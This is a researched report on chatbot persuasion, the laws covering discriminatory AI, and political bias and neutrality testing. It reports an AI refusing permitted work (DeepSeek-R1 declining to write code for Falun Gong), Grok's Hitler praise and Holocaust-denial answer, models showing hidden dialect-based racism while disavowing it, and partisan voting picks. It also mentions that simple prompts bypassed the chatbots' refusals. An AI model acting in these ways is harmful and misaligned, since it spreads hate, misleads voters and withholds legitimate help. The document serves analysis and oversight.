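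The conspiracy experiments are the closest evidence on this question. Many claims that demonise a minority are conspiracy theories, such as the old accusation that Jews secretly control finance. People who were unsure about a theory moved towards it about as readily as away from it, so a chatbot could probably raise belief in that accusation among people who were unsure. This doesn't show that they would then treat Jews worse, because beliefs, feelings and conduct don't necessarily change together. In the refugee study, people's readiness to help changed while their view of refugees did not.

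The 9.7-point gain for refugees doesn't show that a hostile chatbot could achieve the same in reverse. Most people regard kindness to refugees as the respectable answer, which helps a friendly chatbot and hinders a hostile one. Starting points also matter. The Democrats who rated Republicans at 17 out of 100 had much more room to become warmer than colder. Someone who likes a minority could in principle become much colder, but might also argue back or end the conversation. The people most at risk are probably those with a vague suspicion and no settled view, much like the participants Costello and colleagues selected.

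### How long does it last?

Changes in policy opinions lasted longer than changes in warmth towards people. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to some participants after a month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Vargiu and Nai found that about a third of the effect in the American election experiment also remained after a month. By contrast, Lira Luttges and colleagues randomly assigned 1,104 Democrats to a five-minute chat with either a "Republican" chatbot or one that discussed pets. Warmth towards Republicans was 9.8 points higher in the first group immediately afterwards, but only 1.0 point higher a week later. In the planned analysis, that 1.0-point difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero, although a different analysis suggested that about a fifth of the effect remained.

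The topics and lengths of the conversations also differed, so the contrast may not be entirely between opinions and feelings. But it makes sense that a feeling fades when the news and a person's friends work against it every day. In other cases, the news and friends may reinforce the chatbot's message, much as hatred of the Rohingya reached many Facebook users in Myanmar from several sources at once. None of the follow-ups covers that situation.

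### A paid study and daily use

The British participants stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes, though they could have stopped after two exchanges and still been paid. But they had signed up for a survey, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political discussions with a chatbot in their own time. David Rand, a senior author of both December papers, similarly told Waldron that a chatbot can persuade only people who engage with it.

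This is a strong objection to fears about a campaign's chatbot, which voters can easily ignore. It is weaker for a general assistant, which people already use for recipes and homework and sometimes ask about politics. Like the participants in the study by Fisher and colleagues, these users have not been told to expect persuasion. But they may read only two slanted sentences, while the experiments gave participants several minutes of argument.

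None of these studies followed people who used a slightly biased chatbot every day for months. The effects might accumulate, or people might learn to discount its opinions. Costello and colleagues found that frequent users of AI were harder to persuade and people who trusted AI were easier to persuade, while political views made no reliable difference. Daily use could plausibly increase both experience and trust, so these findings don't show whether it would make people easier or harder to persuade.

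Small effects can still matter when a single owner reaches millions of people. Suppose 10 million voters use a chatbot, one in 20 asks it about an election, and its bias changes the vote of one in 100 of those. The bias would then change 5,000 votes. If two-thirds of the effect fades before polling day, about 1,700 remain, which is enough to decide a very close race but not most others. A rival chatbot with the opposite bias could cancel them out.

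## What does the law forbid?

Most of the law that covers these systems long predates them. Courts have to apply older rules on discrimination and hate speech to a system that sends an alert when it detects someone of a particular ethnicity, or to a hostile chatbot. Those rules differ widely in what someone must prove about intent. The European Union's AI Act is the main exception, because it explicitly bans certain kinds of AI system.

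### Purpose or effect

The 1965 International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination defines racial discrimination as a distinction based on race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin that has the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights, so a state can break the treaty without meaning to.

The word "effect" has limits, though. In 2021, in Qatar's case against the United Arab Emirates, the International Court of Justice held that a measure is not racial discrimination merely because it has side effects on a group. The treaty clearly covers a police camera that labels Uyghurs, but it is much less certain to cover a system like the hospital software, whose bias nobody had noticed. The listed grounds also leave out religion and political opinion. The treaty protects Uyghurs and Rohingya as ethnic groups, but it would not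 cover a system that targeted converts to Islam or members of a political party.

The convention binds states, which must use their national laws to stop companies from discriminating. China joined in 1981 and the United States in 1994, but neither accepts the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice over disputes about the convention or lets individuals complain to the committee that monitors it.

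The Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination addressed algorithms in its *General recommendation No. 36 (2020) on preventing and combating racial profiling*. Under its definition, police engage in racial profiling if a person's race, colour, descent, ethnic origin or national origin influences, "to any degree", whom they investigate or whom they judge to be involved in crime. A police force therefore can't defend a risk score by saying that ethnicity was only one of fifty variables. Raids, border checks, immigration decisions and targeting for surveillance can all count as racial profiling.

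Taken literally, the definition also covers an officer who looks for a robber whom a witness described as Uyghur. The committee probably did not mean that. Earlier in the document, it lists the elements that other bodies' definitions share, including the lack of objective criteria or a reasonable justification. A witness's description is an objective criterion, but a belief that Uyghurs tend to be terrorists is not. The committee's own definition leaves that element out, so governments can argue about how much it allows.

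The committee also wants states to define the purpose of a profiling system before buying it, let researchers examine the code, and avoid any technology that an assessment shows to carry a high risk of discrimination. An alarm named after an ethnic group would be very unlikely to pass such an assessment. The committee tells companies not to sell a system if a state's planned or foreseeable use makes the risk of discrimination too great.

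None of this binds anyone directly. General recommendations are "legal guidance" for the treaty's 182 member states, according to the UN statement in the CARICOM Reparations Commission's *UN Committee issues recommendations to combat racial profiling* (2020). The recommendation also covers only law enforcement. The committee notes that AI in social services could deepen racism but does not address that use, so a benefits score like the Dutch one is covered only if fraud investigators count as law enforcement.

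### Incitement to genocide

The Genocide Convention of 1948 makes "direct and public incitement" to genocide a crime even if no genocide follows. It protects national, ethnic, racial and religious groups, and it applies to private individuals as well as officials.

The closest precedent for the owner of a chatbot comes from the United Nations tribunal for Rwanda, which convicted a newspaper editor and two founders of RTLM, a radio station that had broadcast hatred of the Tutsi minority. In 2007 the appeals judges narrowed the convictions. They held that incitement to genocide requires a call for genocidal acts, so hate speech alone is not enough. The call can be in coded language if the audience understands it. The accused must also intend to prompt others to commit genocide and share the aim of destroying the group.

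Grok's praise for Hitler in July 2025 was hateful, but a court applying this test would look for something closer to a call to kill. It would also look for intent in a person, because a criminal court could not recognise any in a language model. If an owner wrote a system prompt ordering a chatbot to urge the killing of a minority, prosecutors could use the prompt as evidence of the owner's intent. An instruction not to be afraid of offending people would not be nearly enough to prove such intent.

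The law is less clear when an owner only tolerates the output. The appeals judges upheld the conviction of one RTLM founder, Ferdinand Nahimana, because he had authority over the station's staff, had reason to know what they were broadcasting, and failed to stop them. This kind of liability requires subordinates who themselves commit a crime, and a program can't commit one. So if a station replaced its presenters with a chatbot, its owner might escape the charge on which Nahimana was convicted, unless prosecutors could prove that the owner personally intended genocide. No international court has tried such a case.

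The word "public" is also difficult to apply to chatbots. Anyone can read Grok's replies on X, but an answer in a private chat goes to one person, even if the same instruction produces the same answer in a million separate chats. The International Criminal Court can try only human beings, so it could not prosecute a company.

### What the EU's AI Act bans

The AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the combined text. Four of the bans in Article 5 are relevant to systems built to target or demonise a group.

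One provision forbids biometric categorisation, which is the use of software to sort individuals by their faces or other bodily data to infer their race, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban covers both selling and using a system for this purpose. It does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired sets of biometric data, or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement".

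The ban on social scoring covers anyone who rates people over time by their social behaviour or their known or predicted personal characteristics. It applies only if the score leads to worse treatment in an unrelated setting, or to worse treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. A city that denied someone a library card because of unpaid parking fines, for example, would be treating them worse in an unrelated setting.

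The Act also forbids predicting whether a person will commit a crime "based solely" on profiling them or assessing their personality. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The word "solely" weakens this ban considerably, because an agency can add some information about conduct to the profile and argue that the ban no longer applies.

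The fourth ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Under the Act, the technique must have either the objective or the effect of distorting people's behaviour. It must also seriously impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The harm can fall on another person or on a group.

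A company that breaks one of these bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a firm with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €140 million. Each country decides how far to fine its own public authorities, which is a serious weakness in a law that covers police and benefits offices.

The Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor runs them. A European army could therefore use a scoring system like Lavender without breaking the Act, though it would still have to obey the law of war. The Act does cover a system that a security service shares with the ordinary police, because that system is not used exclusively for national security.

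The Act allows the systems it calls high-risk but imposes duties on them, such as controlling data quality and keeping humans in charge. The Omnibus postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, migration and access to essential services among the fields affected. AI built into regulated products has until August 2028. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems on the market before the December 2027 date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits office that starts using a score in 2026 thus has nearly four years before the Act's main safeguards apply to it.

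An agency can't easily test a score for ethnic bias without knowing people's ethnicity, which European data protection law generally stops it from collecting. The Omnibus amended the Act to let developers and users of any AI system process such data to find and correct bias, although the change doesn't require anyone to check for it. Developers and users may process the data only if no other data will do, and they must delete it afterwards.

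### Intent and effect in the United States

The US Constitution allows governments to classify people by race only for the most compelling reasons. If a rule does not mention race, the courts look at intent. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a recruitment test for police officers was not unconstitutional just because more Black applicants failed it. Three years later, in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, it added that a violation requires that officials chose the policy "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. A constitutional claim would therefore usually fail against a public agency that kept using software after learning that it was hurting a minority.

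Some statutes also cover unintentional discrimination. The Supreme Court ruled in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) that an employer can't use a test that screens out more Black applicants unless the test relates to the job, and Congress wrote that rule into the employment law in 1991. Housing law has a similar rule. These rules are especially useful against AI because rejected applicants can rarely search a developer's emails for evidence of intent, but they can sometimes find out how many people in each group the software rejected.

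In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop prioritising disparate-impact cases. He described disparate impact as pressure to balance groups by race. The agency that enforces employment law then decided to close complaints based only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department removed the concept from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

A president can't repeal a statute, so job applicants can still sue. In 2024, a federal judge in California ruled that one of them, Derek Mobley, could pursue the software company Workday and not just the employers who used its screening tools. The ruling makes it possible to hold a developer responsible for discrimination by its customers. Under the rules attached to federal funding, however, the Supreme Court held in 2001 that individuals can sue only over intentional discrimination, not over discriminatory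 effects. Only the government could therefore enforce the effects rule against a police force or hospital that took federal money, and the Justice Department has now abandoned that rule.

States have filled some of the gap, but they differ on whether discrimination must be intentional. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating, including by using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. A Texas law that took effect the same day forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact is not enough to prove that intent. If an employer used postcodes in place of ethnicity to choose staff, a rejected applicant in Illinois could cite the use of postcodes as evidence of a violation, while in Texas the state would need evidence of why the designer chose them.

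In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination. The state legislature had already postponed the law's start date.

### An alarm for one ethnic group

A European shopping centre that installed a camera to alert guards to members of an ethnic minority would almost certainly break the AI Act. The law is less clear for the police, because the Act makes an exception for law enforcement. On a broad reading, the exception lets them categorise faces by race as they like. On a narrow reading, it only lets them sort photographs they already hold lawfully, and the Act's preamble supports this by giving hair and eye colour as examples. The narrow reading seems right, since the broad one would exempt the police, who are the most likely to order a system that detects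 ethnicity. But the exception is poorly worded, and a police lawyer could argue for the broad reading.

A police force whose records list ethnicity, as China's do, could also identify people by face and then look up their ethnicity. The ban on categorisation would not apply, because the system would not infer ethnicity from faces. Another part of Article 5 would still restrict live facial recognition in public places to purposes such as finding abducted people, preventing an imminent attack or locating suspects in serious crimes, normally with prior approval from a judge or independent authority. That ban does not cover identifying people later from recordings.

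The Act also covers systems that are sold or used in the EU, or whose output is used there. It probably wouldn't cover a European company that built an ethnicity alarm solely for a police force outside the EU.

In the United States, software that alerts police when it detects someone of a particular race would face the Constitution's strictest test, and it is hard to see how it could pass. The rules for immigration enforcement are looser. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that border agents may treat apparent Mexican ancestry as one factor among several when they stop a car, but not as the only one. This conflicts directly with the UN committee's standard, which rules out relying on race or ethnicity "to any degree". No general federal law forbids a company from building and selling software that produces such alerts.

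China's 2023 measures on generative AI also require developers to prevent discrimination based on ethnicity or belief when they design algorithms and choose training data. The measures apply to services offered to the public, such as chatbots, but not to police cameras. The state would have to enforce any domestic ban on the Uyghur alarms, which its own police asked for.

The remaining restrictions come from other countries' trade law. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations, including Hikvision, Dahua, Megvii and SenseTime, to its Entity List for their part in repression in Xinjiang. American firms, and foreign firms that resell American technology, need a licence to supply anyone on the list. This can cut off a camera maker's supply of American chips and software, but it doesn't ban the maker from selling an ethnicity alarm. A separate law bars US federal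 agencies from buying Hikvision and Dahua equipment.

The evidence suggests that these restrictions were little more than an obstacle. The Hainan county ordered its Hikvision cameras with Uyghur detection three years after the listing, and The China Project reported in 2023 that the company's Uyghur-tracking cameras still used chips from the American firm Nvidia. C4ADS found that Chinese police still relied heavily on Hikvision in 2026. The company's revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 89 billion in 2023. In December 2021 the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime, citing software that could pick out Uyghurs. SenseTime postponed its Hong Kong stock market debut, but went ahead before the end of the month and raised about $740 million.

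Nobody can know what these companies would have sold without the restrictions, so the restrictions may have had a modest effect. The listing may also have put off buyers abroad. But most of the alarm's known customers are Chinese police forces, and American disapproval gives them no reason to stop buying.

### A score that counts nationality

Many laws against racial discrimination do not treat nationality as a form of race or origin, which makes it a convenient variable for someone designing a system to target an immigrant minority. In the Qatar case, the International Court of Justice held that "national origin" in the race convention does not mean a person's current nationality. The EU's Race Equality Directive, which covers jobs, housing and social protection, expressly excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that refusing to hire non-citizens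 is not in itself discrimination by national origin.

The UN committee disagrees with the International Court and has long held that treating non-citizens differently can amount to racial discrimination if the difference is disproportionate to a legitimate aim. European human rights law is stricter still. In *Gaygusuz v. Austria* (1996), a case about Austria's refusal to give a Turkish man emergency unemployment assistance, the European Court of Human Rights said a government needs "very weighty reasons" to treat people differently by nationality alone. Amnesty International calls such grounds "suspect", meaning that courts presume the difference is unjustified, and saving investigators' time is unlikely to overcome that presumption.

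In the US, the law depends on whether a state or the federal government runs the benefits office. In 1971 the Supreme Court struck down state rules that denied welfare to lawfully resident foreigners. Five years later it let the federal government limit their access to Medicare, because Congress has broad power over immigration. A system that scores people by nationality might therefore be unconstitutional in a state office but lawful in a federal one.

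The AI Act does not clearly ban a score like the Dutch one. Officials would say that it predicted incorrect applications, not crimes, and that they used benefits data only for benefits. A claimant could reply that the score led to treatment disproportionate to anything she had done, which the social scoring ban also covers. That argument is strongest where a high score immediately stops payments, and weak where it leads to a phone call. If the system is not banned, it counts as high-risk at most, with deadlines that the EU has just extended. The Dutch regulator had no AI law to apply and based its finding on data protection law.

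European law handles proxies better than its treatment of nationality would suggest. In a Roma district of a Bulgarian town, an electricity company hung its meters six or seven metres up, out of reach, though elsewhere it put them at less than two metres. In *CHEZ* (2015) the EU's Court of Justice held that this could be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons connected with ethnic origin, even though the practice affected everyone in the district, including the woman who complained, who was not Roma. A benefits manager who chose postcodes because a minority lived there would be in much the same position as the company. An analyst who kept postcodes because they improved accuracy would more likely face a claim of indirect discrimination, and could try to justify the choice.

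Officials also can't rely on a human signature as a complete defence. In a 2023 case about Schufa, a German credit agency, the same court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under data protection law if the lender draws strongly on it. The law forbids such decisions when they seriously affect someone, unless an exception applies. In a case about a benefits office, a court would therefore have to ask how often caseworkers depart from the ranking.

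### A chatbot told to denigrate a minority

Two treaties, the race convention and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, require states to outlaw incitement to racial hatred. The covenant also covers religious hatred. The United States ratified both with reservations protecting free speech. Its courts allow governments to punish incitement only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A chatbot that said in every answer that a minority was dishonest would almost certainly be legal there.

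A civil claim would also be hard to win. American defamation law generally protects identifiable people, not large groups, and even an individual can lose. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected a claim by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement, partly because OpenAI warned users that the chatbot made mistakes. US law would be more restrictive if an employer used the hostile chatbot to choose staff, because discrimination law applies to those decisions even when the chatbot's statements are protected speech.

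EU countries must make it a crime to incite hatred publicly and intentionally against a racial, ethnic or religious group, but the AI Act does not ban hateful output. Its ban on manipulation might cover a chatbot that secretly slanted its answers, but only if the slant led people to a decision that causes significant harm. A prosecutor would have to show, for example, that landlords had turned away Muslim tenants because of what the chatbot told them. The persuasion experiments mostly measured opinions rather than decisions of this kind.

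The EU has shown that it can write a stricter rule. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI that produces sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers any system whose design makes such images foreseeable and whose maker has not installed adequate safeguards, without requiring proof that the maker wanted the images. A similar rule for racial hatred would be harder to write, because a court can more easily recognise a faked nude than decide when criticism of a group becomes incitement.

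France has gone furthest in testing whether existing criminal law can reach the people behind a chatbot. Publicly denying the Holocaust is a crime there, punishable by up to a year in prison. In November 2025 Grok told a user in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection against typhus, a standard lie of Holocaust deniers. LDH and SOS Racisme's *Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X* (2025) announced a criminal complaint by the two French rights groups and a referral to Arcom, the media regulator. Ministers also reported the posts, calling them "manifestly illicit", according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2025).

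Paris prosecutors had already opened an inquiry into X in January 2025, after a member of parliament alleged that biased algorithms were distorting the platform, according to Arab News' *French prosecutors seek charges against Elon Musk and X*. They added Grok's posts to the inquiry and told the news agency AFP that they would analyse how the AI works, according to Justice Info's *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*. Investigators searched X's Paris offices in February 2026, and Musk ignored a summons for questioning on 20 April.

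On 6 May the prosecutors passed the case to investigating judges. The Parquet de Paris (2026), the city's prosecution service, listed nine groups of suspected offences, most of them about images and data. The last is denial of a crime against humanity "facilitated" by Grok. The prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, which in France makes someone a suspect but is not a finding of guilt. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) explains that the judges can do this by warrant if the people concerned don't appear. In July 2025 Musk called the original inquiry "politically motivated". According to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026), Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling for his formal investigation in late August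 2026, in a book about to be published.

The word "facilitated" suggests that the prosecutors see Grok as the means of the offence and a person or company as the offender. They will then need to prove intent, which French criminal law requires unless a statute provides otherwise. The rights groups argue that the post was predictable because X's algorithms favour hateful content and the company moderates little. This may show only that X tolerated such posts, which may not be enough to prove intent. Instructions and internal messages about what the company knew would be far better evidence, so the promised analysis of the system matters more than the post itself. Yaccarino left X in July 2025, four months before the Auschwitz reply, so any case against her over Holocaust denial would need other evidence.

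The EU's Digital Services Act avoids the problem of intent by requiring very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content, with fines of up to 6% of turnover. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X has published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok. She argues that X should have covered Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026, and the US government was putting heavy pressure on the Commission to be more lenient with platforms.

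Vergnolle fears that if the Commission can't act against illegal sexual images of children, where the law is clearest, it has little chance with more disputed content. The Omnibus has at least made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor, under the AI Act, of AI systems that run on their provider's own general-purpose model and of those built into very large platforms. Grok on X appears to fit both descriptions. The office can demand information and carry out inspections, which might finally show outsiders the instructions behind an answer.

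Laws against offensive output can also protect the powerful. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts because they insulted President Erdoğan.

### Bans or regulated use

Amnesty International wants states to prohibit risk profiling in policing, migration and social security, and in other areas to require safeguards such as disclosure and a right to redress. Part of its case is scientific. A government that scores people for fraud is predicting human behaviour, but it usually trains the model on whatever administrative records it has, which a careful social scientist would not accept as a sample. Amnesty cites researchers who call the practice pseudoscience, and concludes that better data can't fix it.

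The Australian Human Rights Commission argues for regulation, though its argument is about facial recognition, not risk scores. It notes that police in Delhi used the technology in 2018 to reunite nearly 3,000 missing children with their parents in four days, and more than 10,000 within 15 months. The Indian government also used it in 2020 to help arrest people protesting against a citizenship law that critics said marginalised Muslims. The commission therefore proposes a moratorium on high-risk uses, including in policing, until parliament passes a law with effective safeguards.

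Matching a lost child with a photograph requires no ethnic label, so the Delhi example doesn't support keeping ethnicity alarms. Legislators could forbid the labels without losing anything the commission values. The case for forbidding risk scores is less clear. A benefits office without a score still has to choose whom to check, and officials who follow their hunches can be as prejudiced as a model and leave less for an auditor to examine. A lottery would avoid both problems but would miss some fraud.

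The EU's timetable is the best argument for Amnesty's position. Regulation protects people only once it applies, and the EU, which has gone further than most governments, has delayed its rules for high-risk systems by sixteen months while leaving the systems in use. The commission's moratorium would keep the technology out of use until safeguards are in place.

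## Who decides what is neutral, and what can restrain an owner?

Discrimination law protects race and religion far more widely than political opinion. In many US states, a private employer can legally reject applicants for their politics. In *Algorithmic Political Bias in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the philosopher Uwe Peters (2022) argues that social norms also protect political opinion less. He thinks this makes political bias in AI more likely to arise and harder to remove than racial or gender bias.

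### Is political bias harder to remove?

Peters begins by comparing political and racial bias in people. In democracies, most people know they are supposed to suppress contempt for another race, but politicians insult their opponents in public and their supporters applaud. He thinks some of this hostility is healthy, because a democracy needs people who will fight over policy, but it also affects decisions where politics should be irrelevant. In an experiment by Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood, Americans chose which of two students deserved a scholarship. Most picked the student from their own party, even when the other had better grades, and party influenced their choices more than race did.

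Software can then learn from such decisions. If recruiters have marked down applicants who campaigned for the other party, a hiring program trained on their records will do the same, and the recruiters are less likely to notice than if they had marked down women. Applicants can't protect themselves by keeping quiet about their political views, because postcodes, degree subjects and social media activity act as proxies for them. Peters also cites a 2021 study in which software shown pairs of faces, one liberal and one conservative, told them apart 72% of the time. People did so 55% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

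The evidence that people discriminate by party is good, though much of it is American. Peters did not test any hiring programs, so applying this evidence to software is an inference. He also accepts that racial and gender bias may be more common and more harmful.

Strong norms can also make a bias harder to find. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported that language models made racist decisions about people based on their dialect while explicitly disavowing racism, a result that Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. An auditor who only asked such a model about race would have missed this bias.

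For chatbots, the claim that political bias is harder to remove looks weaker than it did in 2022. Developers now test for it routinely, and Phan and colleagues greatly reduced it in one model with about 1,000 training prompts. But they first had to decide what an unbiased answer would look like, and Peters has a point here. Nearly everyone agrees that a hiring program should not mark down Black applicants, but people disagree about how a chatbot should discuss abortion. Governments have started to write their own definitions of an unbiased answer.

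### What Washington demands

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is "truth-seeking", which means putting accuracy first and admitting uncertainty. The second is "ideological neutrality", which means developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

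The order binds agencies and, through them, their suppliers. It does not cover the private market, so Gab can keep offering Arya to the public. If Gab published Arya's instructions, the exception for visible judgments would help it meet the second principle, but a chatbot told to doubt the Holocaust would still fail the first.

Agencies judge compliance mostly from vendors' documents. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, set out the procedure in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). A vendor must supply at least a usage policy, a summary of how the model was built and tested, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. An agency can also ask for the system prompt, the results of bias tests, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. The guidance contains no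 pass mark and no list of correct answers. It exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless OMB extends it. If a vendor refuses to fix a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the vendor pays for removing the model.

Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections to a draft contract clause, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then removed most of that language. The new clause requires only "reasonable efforts" to make a model respond factually, but it lets the government run its own tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", and suspend a model at any time (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an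 AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). In October 2026 the Pentagon told its buyers that they must follow the White House directives, and gave them contract language to adapt (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

Supporters of the order can point to Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 drew Black and Asian people when users asked for pictures of Vikings or America's founders. Google had tuned it to show a range of people without allowing for history. The order cites this kind of error as its main example. A government is also entitled to specify what it buys, and few taxpayers would want a civil servant's AI research assistant to favour a political party. Trump said more bluntly that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

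One objection to the order is that a government policing bias can impose its own. The order's only example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and it lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it says DEI brings into AI. But NIST, a federal agency, uses the category "systemic bias" for institutions whose ordinary rules favour some groups. A chatbot that explained this category accurately might satisfy the order's first principle and look suspect under the second. The research institute Brookings argues that the order politicises AI, and describes Trump's position as the inverse of Biden's, whose AI order stressed protection against discrimination.

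OMB dropped the reference to DEI when it restated the principle, which made the wording more even-handed. GSA's version is vaguer still, and that may not be an improvement, because a company can dispute a definition more easily than "other factors determined by the Government".

### What Beijing demands

Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", as Uren (2025) notes in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*. The Communist Party's official list of these values includes democracy, equality and patriotism, which gives a developer little guidance. The 2023 measures on generative AI are more specific. They forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image, undermines national unity, or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred.

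The measures bind anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard sets out the tests. The provider compiles at least 2,000 questions and puts a random sample of at least 1,000 to the chatbot. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A second set contains questions the chatbot should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. A third set contains questions it should answer, including some about China's political system and history. It may refuse no more than 5% of these, so a provider can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

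Chinese officials say the rules protect national security and social stability. The ban on ethnic hatred has counterparts in many democracies. But a Uyghur's account of the camps could count as undermining national unity, so the same rules that forbid a chatbot to demonise Uyghurs can also stop it from describing what the state has done to them. DeepSeek-R1 has refused to write code for Falun Gong, as one would expect when its developer works under such rules, although nobody has shown that the rules caused the refusals.

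The US government asks AI companies for neutrality, at least in name, and a company that disagrees loses the government as a customer. The Chinese government asks for loyalty and bars companies that disagree from offering their chatbots to the public. In the US, a vendor can also complain publicly and go to court, and the complaints about the draft clause seem to have had some effect.

The governments all have a stake in how the models answer. American officials can now test whether a model is biased on subjects that include the president who signed the order. The effect could also spread beyond government, since a company might rather change one model for everybody than maintain two. OMB's guidance gives companies a way to avoid this, because it treats extra instructions for a particular customer as an acceptable control.

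### Four meanings of "neutral"

One definition of neutrality is equal treatment of mirrored requests, so a chatbot that writes a good essay in favour of a Democratic health plan should write an equally good one for the Republican plan. Another is that each answer should present the competing positions fairly. Some people care most about factual accuracy, whichever side the facts help. Others want the chatbot to decline to take sides.

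These definitions of neutrality conflict on the question that caused trouble for Grok in 2025, whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. Suppose one user asks for an essay arguing that the right has been worse, and another asks for the same essay about the left. Equal treatment calls for two equally forceful essays. But several studies support the view that right-wing violence has been deadlier, so an accurate chatbot would attach more warnings to the second essay, and could score lower on a test that compares mirrored requests. If each essay gave both sides equal space, readers might conclude that the evidence was evenly divided. A chatbot that refused both requests would favour nobody, but it would withhold facts that anyone could look up. Under the accuracy definition, Grok's answer that right-wing violence had been deadlier would have needed no change, but Musk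 called it false and said he was working on it.

The conflict between accuracy and balance also affects training. Phan and colleagues cite research in which training models to be truthful made them lean further left. The facts may have favoured the left on the questions used, or the data labelled as true may themselves have been slanted.

Accuracy should probably take priority when a question has a factual answer, and equal treatment when people disagree about values. But people also disagree about which questions are factual and which are about values.

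Refusal is also a weak safeguard because a model that declines to take sides can still have a political lean. Before the 2026 midterms, the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch story. GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

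OpenAI replied that Convovo had used the developer interface, not ChatGPT. The consumer apps did refuse to choose. But Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, said simple prompts bypassed the refusals and the apps' choices then largely matched the earlier ones, according to Sizov's Ukrainian-language report, *Grok chooses Republicans, and OpenAI chooses Democrats* (2026).

The percentages don't measure how strongly either model leans. A model with a very slight preference for one party in every race would pick that party nearly every time if it had to choose. People also rarely ask a model how to vote. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of Claude's US conversations in a one-week sample. Such requests were much more common in judicial races and ballot measures than in better-known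 contests, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Judging by the persuasion experiments, a lean would probably matter most in those less familiar contests.

### How the companies test themselves

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from angrily liberal through neutral to angrily conservative. An AI grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The grader checks whether the answer dismisses or inflames the user's view, presents a political opinion as the model's own, covers one side selectively, or refuses without good reason.

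The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, the worst of which had scored 0.138. Neutral questions caused little bias. Angry questions caused more, and angry liberal questions caused more than angry conservative ones. OpenAI used one of its own models, GPT-5, to grade its models' answers. The test also left out web search, so it could not detect bias in the models' choice of sources.

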